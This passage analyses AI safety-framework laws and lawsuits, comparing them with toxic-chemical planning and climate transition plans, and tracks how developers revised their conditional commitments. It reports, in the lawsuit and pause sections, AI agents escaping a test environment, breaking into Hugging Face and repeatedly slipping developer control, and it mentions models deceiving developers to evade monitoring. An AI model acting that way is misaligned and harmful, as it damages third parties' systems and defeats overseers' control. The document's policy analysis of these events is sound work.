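US state laws on toxic chemicals offer a closer test of a duty to plan. In the early 1990s, 14 states began to require factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use less. At least one of these laws, in Massachusetts, didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Factories nationwide already had to report their toxic releases to a federal register each year, so researchers could compare states with and without planning laws.

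Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 factories, comparing those legally required to plan with those that were not. Toxic releases fell more at the factories that had to plan, and those factories were also more likely to take steps to produce less toxic waste. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) gives the reduction as 30%. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, describe an early version of the same research, in which factories subject to the planning laws cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) more than comparable factories that were not.

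The effect is surprisingly large for laws that could let a factory ignore its own plan. It fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which managers who have to look for savings act on the ones they find.

Six years after the laws took effect, the difference between the two groups of factories had disappeared. One possible explanation is that the laws worked only temporarily, and factories that cut their releases through planning later returned to their earlier levels. Another is that the other factories copied what the first group learned from planning and made similar cuts, so the benefit spread to both groups.

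Some evidence supports the second explanation. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that pollution-prevention information spread to other states, mostly between factories in the same industry. The state programmes they examined cut average releases by 11–15%. But these programmes consisted mainly of technical advice, training, grants, fees and penalties for not reporting, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of requiring plans.

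*Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* (Ramirez Harrington, 2013) found that mandatory planning led factories owned by S&P 500 companies to adopt more pollution prevention measures between 1991 and 2001, but did not meaningfully reduce their pollution. The factories may have chosen measures that improved their image. Numerical goals did reduce pollution, but only at factories that had faced a lot of enforcement action.

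Ramirez Harrington's result is hard to reconcile with Bennear's. That study covered factories owned by large companies, and *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* cites research suggesting that larger firms gain more from planning than small ones, which would make the discrepancy harder to explain. The two studies used different statistical methods and covered different periods. Bennear's much larger sample is a reason to give that result more weight, but because the studies disagree, 30% is better read as a high estimate than a typical one.

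Both studies also rely on factories' own reports, and a factory that had just promised to cut its releases had a reason to report low figures. Bui and Kapon found that fees and penalties changed reported releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. They also found that about half of all releases in the federal register, by weight, were of substances that the Clean Air Act also regulated, and that the register labelled many of these substances incorrectly. In one group of 17 that the Act covered, it flagged only two. Researchers who tried to exclude such chemicals may therefore have credited softer programmes with cuts that the Act had forced.

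Similar schemes have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash describe a federal programme launched in 1998 in which metal finishing firms promised better management and ambitious goals. The firms had improved since 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. In another study, factories whose customers required them to adopt environmental management systems reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills, but no difference on other measures. Coglianese and Nash judge that making firms manage environmental problems can help, but that the gains are too small and unreliable for governments to rely mainly on this approach.

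### Why no study tests Article 22

The EU repealed Article 22 before it applied, so the nearest evidence comes from two duties that each resemble only part of it. One required British companies to report their emissions, but not to write a plan. The other required American factories to plan, but only for chemicals on their own sites, where one engineer could often find and fix the problem. Article 22 would have required companies to plan for the whole business and use their best efforts to carry out the plan. No researcher has measured the effect of those two requirements together.

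If the EU had kept the article, researchers could have compared the largest companies, which would have had to comply first, with smaller companies that were not yet covered. They could also have compared companies just above and just below the threshold of 1,000 employees. Neither comparison would have been perfect, because some companies began preparing in 2024 and large companies also have to report under the CSRD. If a legislature introduces a plan duty for AI developers, its effect will be even harder to measure because the law will cover only five to eight companies.

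### How weak plans can still have measurable effects

Bennear's finding is consistent with the poor grades that auditors give to climate plans, because auditors grade the finished document, while the benefits in the American states came largely from the work managers did to prepare their plans. A manager who has to list every use of a solvent might discover that a leaking tank wastes $50,000 a year, and repair it. The plan could still get a very low grade for being vague about everything else.

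The British results are harder to reconcile with those of Jiang and colleagues. If investors and journalists ignore missed targets, it isn't obvious why publishing emissions would make a company reduce them. Managers may themselves react to seeing the figures. Another possible explanation is that a company can't quietly drop a figure the law requires in every annual report, as it can a voluntary target. Jiang and colleagues' finding about mandatory disclosure fits this, because a company might cut its emissions somewhat under a reporting rule and still hide a target it is going to miss.

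The studies agree much more about expensive measures. Many of the researchers and officials at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought the largest environmental improvements depend on major investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that a planning requirement alone could produce either. Auditors find that few companies commit money to their climate plans. In the American states, the gains from planning may have faded because factories had used up the cheap options. On this evidence, a law that only required planning might lead a steelmaker to fix its leaks and insulate its pipes, but probably not to replace a blast furnace. An AI developer under such a law might test its models earlier or fix a gap in its monitoring, yet still release a profitable model that its own staff considered too risky.

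There is also very little evidence on whether planning prevents rare disasters. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the United States made offshore oil companies assess their risks, plan for them and submit to independent audits. Norway and the UK had introduced similar rules after earlier accidents. Even so, according to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, it is too early to measure how well these rules work offshore. Toxic releases happen every year at thousands of factories, so a 30% change can be detected in the data. An AI catastrophe might never happen even if developers ignored their plans, so several years without one would be very weak evidence that the plans were working.

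## Laws that already require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to write a plan and carry it out, roughly what Article 22 would have required of other companies. New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties, which most large developers meet by following a code of practice. None of these laws limits how much risk a developer may create.

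### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, need a safety framework. A start-up with $100 million of revenue that trained such a model would not need one, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, a dangerous model could fall below the compute threshold.

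The official summary in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* says a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the developer:

- sets and tests for capability thresholds that indicate a catastrophic risk;
- chooses safeguards, and checks that they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
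- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- responds to serious safety incidents;
- manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight;
- takes account of national and international standards;
- makes sure that its staff follow the framework.

SB 53 is more specific than Article 22 about which subjects a plan must cover, but it gives developers far more freedom in how they address each one. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside testing but could choose to use very little of it.

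The operative text also requires the developer to comply with its framework, without a qualifier such as "best efforts". If a developer promises in its framework to test each model for biological weapons risks before release and then skips a test, it has broken the law, even if it tried to run it. This is closer to an obligation of result than anything in Article 22, but the required result is only that the developer does what it promised, not that its model is safe. Because the developer writes the framework, it can also promise only to "make reasonable efforts to test", which turns its duty back into an obligation of means.

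A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid weakening a framework, and several developers had weakened theirs before it took effect. The 30 days appear to run from the date of the change, so a developer could remove a test, release the model the following week, and explain the removal afterwards. Article 22 required less, since a company could lower a target without justifying it.

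With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outsiders played in them. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that developers must also send the state catastrophic risk assessments covering models they use internally, by default every three months. Staff use a new model before customers do, so reports published only at release would not cover the period when the developer knows least about the model.

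Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a model escaping its developer's control, if this causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

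SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which matters because evidence that a developer ignored its framework will mostly be inside the company. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing it. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague skipped a required test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law, but not necessarily those who report a danger that is legal.

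Only the state's attorney general can enforce the framework rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that is 0.002% of turnover. Under Article 22, the maximum would have been at least $2.5 billion. A week's delay to a major model could easily cost more than $1 million, so SB 53 probably relies more on developers' fear of embarrassment and of lawsuits under other laws than on its fines.

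### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that standard regardless of what the developer's own framework allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban and copied much of California's law.

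From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, so a developer based in San Francisco is covered if its models are deployed in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, as in California.

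New York's act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and lacks California's whistleblower protections. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended act also gives the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules. This difference is more important because the department may be able to fill in details that California left to developers. Its staff know how to examine a company's risk controls, but probably not how to tell whether a model can help build a weapon.

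### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risk. There is no revenue test. The article requires companies that supply these models in the EU to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and tampering, but it does not mention a safety framework.

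The framework comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary. A company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, and one that doesn't must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

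A company that follows the code first writes a framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company defines measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains why risk at a given tier is acceptable with the safeguards it plans. At least one tier must be beyond what its current models can do. Where possible, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. Few other provisions in laws or codes require AI developers to give anything like the dates in a transition plan.

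Suppose a company defines three risk tiers for biological weapons: a model in the lowest can repeat textbook knowledge, one in the middle can guide a biology graduate through laboratory work, and one in the highest can replace a team of experts. If tests place a new model in the middle tier, the company must show that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable under its own criteria, with a margin for error. If they don't, the code requires the company not to release the model until they do.

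Before release, the company normally sends the AI Office a model report with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. California only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supervisors have similar authority over banks' transition plans. As with those plans, the public can have less information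 than the regulator, because the AI Office receives the full frameworks and model reports while outsiders may get only summaries.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

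The companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the January deadline also covers board reviews. These duties concern who checks a developer's work, which is where SB 53 is weakest.

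An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but the companies are due to have auditors a month before they have minimum standards. Until then, an auditor could check whether a developer follows its own framework but would have little basis for calling the framework inadequate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because a developer that can pick and replace its own auditor is likely to pick a lenient one.

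No agency can fine a company for leaving the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

| | Disclose a plan | Adopt a plan | Carry it out | Achieve a set level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, to the public | Yes | Yes, as the developer wrote it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, to the public | Yes | Yes, as the developer wrote it | No |
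| EU AI Act, through the code | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, for companies that rely on the code | Yes | No fixed level, but the company must mitigate systemic risks |
| White House Accord | Not its main subject | Voluntary controls and audits | Voluntary | No |
| Article 22 (repealed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, through best efforts | No, but the plan had to aim at 1.5 °C |

### Whether federal law could replace the state laws

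Congress could override the state laws, much as the EU removed Article 22 before it applied. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

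Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic support a pending bill (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). California's law should be harder to remove than Article 22 was, because it has already applied for almost a year.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law did not cover what happened. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the reporting threshold met. Under the law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had injured nobody. A lawyer might have argued that the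 agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but that would have been much harder to prove than the intrusion.

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, and in August asked California to tighten the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an intrusion like the one into Hugging Face, but not a model that damaged only its developer's own systems.

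On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights the public shares, such as letting factory fumes drift over a town. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet.

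OpenAI's promises still matter to the case. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it tested models under strict control and with robust monitoring, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those assurances were misleading, they could be fraudulent practices under the Unfair Competition Law, even without a framework statute. The "unlawful" part of that law also lets a claimant rely on a breach of another statute, so a developer that ignored its published framework could face an Unfair Competition Law claim as well as a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general could then ask a judge to order changes to how the developer works, which he could not do with SB 53's fines.

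Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be about $400,000 for the two defendants together. California judges have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled. Under that method, a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant.

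OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major developer has found. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors evidence, and if OpenAI loses mainly because of what it disclosed, other developers will disclose less. The state says OpenAI disclosed far too little and responded to its subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted documents. No court has yet ruled on either account.

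A few days earlier, four campaign groups had brought a wider case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm" from their technology. Most of the defendants have published frameworks, so the groups will in effect be asking a judge to find that those frameworks aren't realistic plans. Unlike the attorney general, they must also show that they lost money or property themselves. The Unfair Competition Law contains no standard for an adequate AI safety plan, so the judge will face the same difficulty as the Dutch judges did with Shell.

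A dispute in February 2026 shows what a case under SB 53 might look like. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. If the attorney general had sued, a court would have had to interpret a document OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity in its own favour at the next update.

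### How good the frameworks are

As with transition plans, outside assessors give AI safety frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so any developer could improve considerably by copying its competitors.

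Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate, capability thresholds at which it would pause development, and a systematic way of looking for risks nobody had thought of. The missing limit matters most for a law like SB 53, because without one nobody can show that a developer exceeded its risk tolerance.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, and its reviewers' grades involve more judgement than a checklist does, but the index's results are consistent with those of Stelling and colleagues.

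Both assessments came before SB 53 took effect, so they are useful mainly as a baseline for judging whether the law improves anything. If someone repeats the scoring with the same criteria in 2027, higher scores would be some evidence that legal duties help, although the incidents of 2026 and investor pressure would also have given developers reasons to rewrite their frameworks. A well-written framework also doesn't establish that a developer is safe, because an assessor who reads only the framework can't see whether the developer did the analysis behind it.

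### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Article 22 set a climate goal that companies could not choose for themselves. A steelmaker could argue about which decarbonisation pathway to follow, but a plan consistent with 3 °C of warming would not have complied. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code, by contrast, the developer decides which abilities are dangerous and how much risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place.

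The argument for letting developers set their own risk thresholds is that nobody else is ready to set them. Governments have agreed on a temperature limit but not on a maximum probability of an AI catastrophe. A legislature that guessed could easily set the limit too high or too low, and the law would be slow to correct. Developers have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. If they publish their thresholds, regulators can compare them, and a sensible standard may emerge.

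Critics object that a developer deciding how much risk is acceptable profits from a lenient answer, while other people bear most of the risk. In civil aviation, regulators require catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. Boeing and Airbus know far more about their aircraft than any regulator does, but few people would let them decide how many crashes are acceptable, because that is not a technical question and the answer should come from the people who might be on board or underneath.

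These laws also give developers an incentive to promise little. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model with dangerous biological abilities until two outside teams have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, and another promises to apply "safeguards that we judge appropriate". Both release such a model after a single outside test. In California, only the first has broken the law, even though the risk to the public is the same. Liability for transition plans created the same problem, but it is worse here because no external goal stops the second developer from promising even less.

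The defence is a convincing reason not to write a number into a statute in 2026, but a less convincing reason to have no outside standard at all. California and New York both considered standards that did not rely on a number. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's original bill would have banned unreasonably risky deployments. A developer with a vague framework and no working safeguards would have breached either standard, but may not be in breach of the laws that replaced those bills.

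EU law partly provides an outside standard. A company that follows the code must justify its criteria to the AI Office, and Article 55 separately requires it to mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore argue that a company broke the law even though it stayed within its own tiers. Its success will depend on the available benchmarks, which at first will mostly be other developers' frameworks. ClientEarth's objection to measuring companies against their own industry would also apply here.

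California has begun to reconsider whether AI developers alone should decide what counts as acceptable safety. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the governor told state agencies in September to develop safety regulations. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. In November his office announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If those standards include a minimum level of safety, California's developers will no longer make that decision alone.

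## How AI companies' conditional commitments differ from emissions targets

A company that sets an emissions target promises to cut emissions by a certain amount by a certain date, such as 40% less carbon dioxide by 2030. Anyone with its annual figures can see whether it is on course. Under most promises in AI safety frameworks, the developer doesn't have to do anything until a test shows that a model has reached a capability threshold. California already holds developers to such promises and New York soon will, so it matters how much outsiders can check before a model reaches the threshold.

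METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted conditional commitments in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first such policy that month. A year later Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such promises "if-then commitments". He argued that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

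Conditional commitments have an advantage over targets with fixed dates because nobody knows whether the first model able to shut down a power grid will appear in 2027 or 2032. A developer that promised better security by 2030 might be three years too late, or might spend the money long before it had a model worth stealing.

### From threat to decision

A conditional commitment has five parts. The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. For example, criminals might steal a model's weights and use the model to attack hospitals. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the ability that would make this plausible, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. It runs evaluations to test whether a model has that ability. It specifies the safeguard it will need at the threshold, in this case security strong enough to stop criminals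 from stealing the weights. Finally, someone compares the test results with the safeguards and decides whether to continue, add protection or stop. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make that decision.

In METR's template, *pre frontier safety framework*, the developer promises to adopt safeguards "before our models develop hazardous capabilities". Its tests therefore have to give enough warning for the developer to finish the safeguards first.

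In its first policy, Anthropic tried to guarantee that warning with a safety margin. It promised to test its models whenever their effective compute, which combines training computation with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase away from the threshold. Because the next test would come after only a fourfold increase, a model that passed should have stayed below the threshold until then.

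In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin in its policy, and that its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. It replaced the margin with informal estimates. The margin would have shown how far away the trigger was, so the change, though honest, removed the part of the policy most like a yearly emissions figure.

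### Checking both promises in 2027

Suppose a steelmaker emitted 10 Mt in 2024 and promised to cut that by 40%, to 6 Mt, by 2030. At a steady pace it would emit 8 Mt in 2027, but it reports 9.2 Mt. It has cut 0.8 Mt in three years and must cut another 3.2 Mt in the next three, which is four times as fast. The company hasn't broken its promise, but shareholders can already ask which furnace it will replace to catch up.

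Suppose an AI developer promised in 2024 to protect its model weights against well-funded criminals before any of its models could break into a well-defended company network unaided. In mid-2027 its newest model fails a test of this ability, so the developer has kept its promise whether the security work is almost finished or hasn't started. If the work needs another 18 months and the next model passes the test in six, the developer must hold that model back for a year or break its promise. Its staff could have seen this problem coming, but outsiders probably could not.

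| | 40% cut in emissions by 2030 | Secure weights before a named cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| What can an outsider verify in 2027? | Emissions so far and the pace still needed | Published test results; usually little about how ready the security is |
| When does a breach occur? | At the end of 2030 | When a model reaches the threshold without the security in place |
| Who has the evidence? | Anyone who reads the company's audited figures | Mainly the developer |
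| How can the company redefine its terms? | Change the base year or switch to an intensity target | Raise the threshold, change the test, or exclude some attackers |

The conditional promise is stricter about timing. If the dangerous ability arrives in 2027, the developer must have its safeguards ready that year, whereas the steelmaker can fall behind for three more years before it misses its target.

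### How a developer can redefine its terms

A company with an emissions target and an AI developer with a conditional commitment can both avoid a breach by changing what they promised, but the developer has more terms to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of revisions since 2023, so readers can see how such changes happen.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model reached the company's threshold for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the threshold would instead lead only to further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered required the stronger safeguards.

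In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard already excluded state-backed insiders, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders too. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons would be more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal its weights.

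Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. Since July, a model that makes research dramatically faster doesn't cross the threshold if something else slows progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which in that case would not yet have begun.

All these reasons are plausible, and a developer should correct a misplaced threshold. But outsiders can't easily distinguish a correction from an attempt to avoid the commitment, especially when the change comes just before the commitment is due. If a steelmaker changed its base year eight days before publishing its emissions, investors could still recalculate the result under the old rule. To check whether Anthropic had met its old standard, they would need confidential information about its security.

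Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold also takes judgement. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if its competitors don't.

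Anthropic says its commitments are conditional because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when they made important decisions. The old promise to pause was valuable to them because it would have applied when pausing was expensive. Like companies whose climate targets disappeared before 2020, Anthropic dropped its promise before it came due, though it announced and explained the change. Its strongest defence is that keeping the promise in place would have misled people if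 it no longer intended to pause alone.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
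- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a case where three developers have equally capable models and one of the developers is careless. That may well be the most likely case, since Anthropic's chief executive says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

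If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case, it must explain why. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report on its models. If it argues that its models add little to the danger competitors already create, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules require Anthropic to give reasons, and it could follow all of them while releasing a model it considers dangerous.

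Other developers already had exceptions for competition. OpenAI added one when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's earlier commitment was also conditional, because a footnote in its 2024 policy let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

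Under these exceptions, the trigger depends on other companies' safeguards as well as the developer's own model. To check for a breach, an outsider would have to know how well a competitor's model is protected, which the competitor may keep secret. By contrast, a steelmaker's target of 6 Mt does not change with other steelmakers' emissions.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI training in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to the Hugging Face break-in and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

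This is the best evidence from 2026 that a capability threshold can influence a developer before a model has definitely crossed it. It is not conclusive, because the break-in happened at about the same time and might have caused a pause on its own.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that engineers use to show that an aircraft or nuclear plant is safe enough. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous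 as those industries do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could test the 35-second limit today, regardless of the model's capabilities, so it is closer to an emissions figure than to a commitment that applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold.

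In November, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wants to slow it down. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better alignment and security for its next model than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision. The passage gives a month for the restart but no test that the security must pass first.

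Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial when competitors are so close together. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about its effect. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

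The forecast measures how much later dangerous models will arrive, not whether Anthropic will make its weights harder to steal in those six weeks, which was one of the main purposes of the delay. If Anthropic does, the delay could be worthwhile even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

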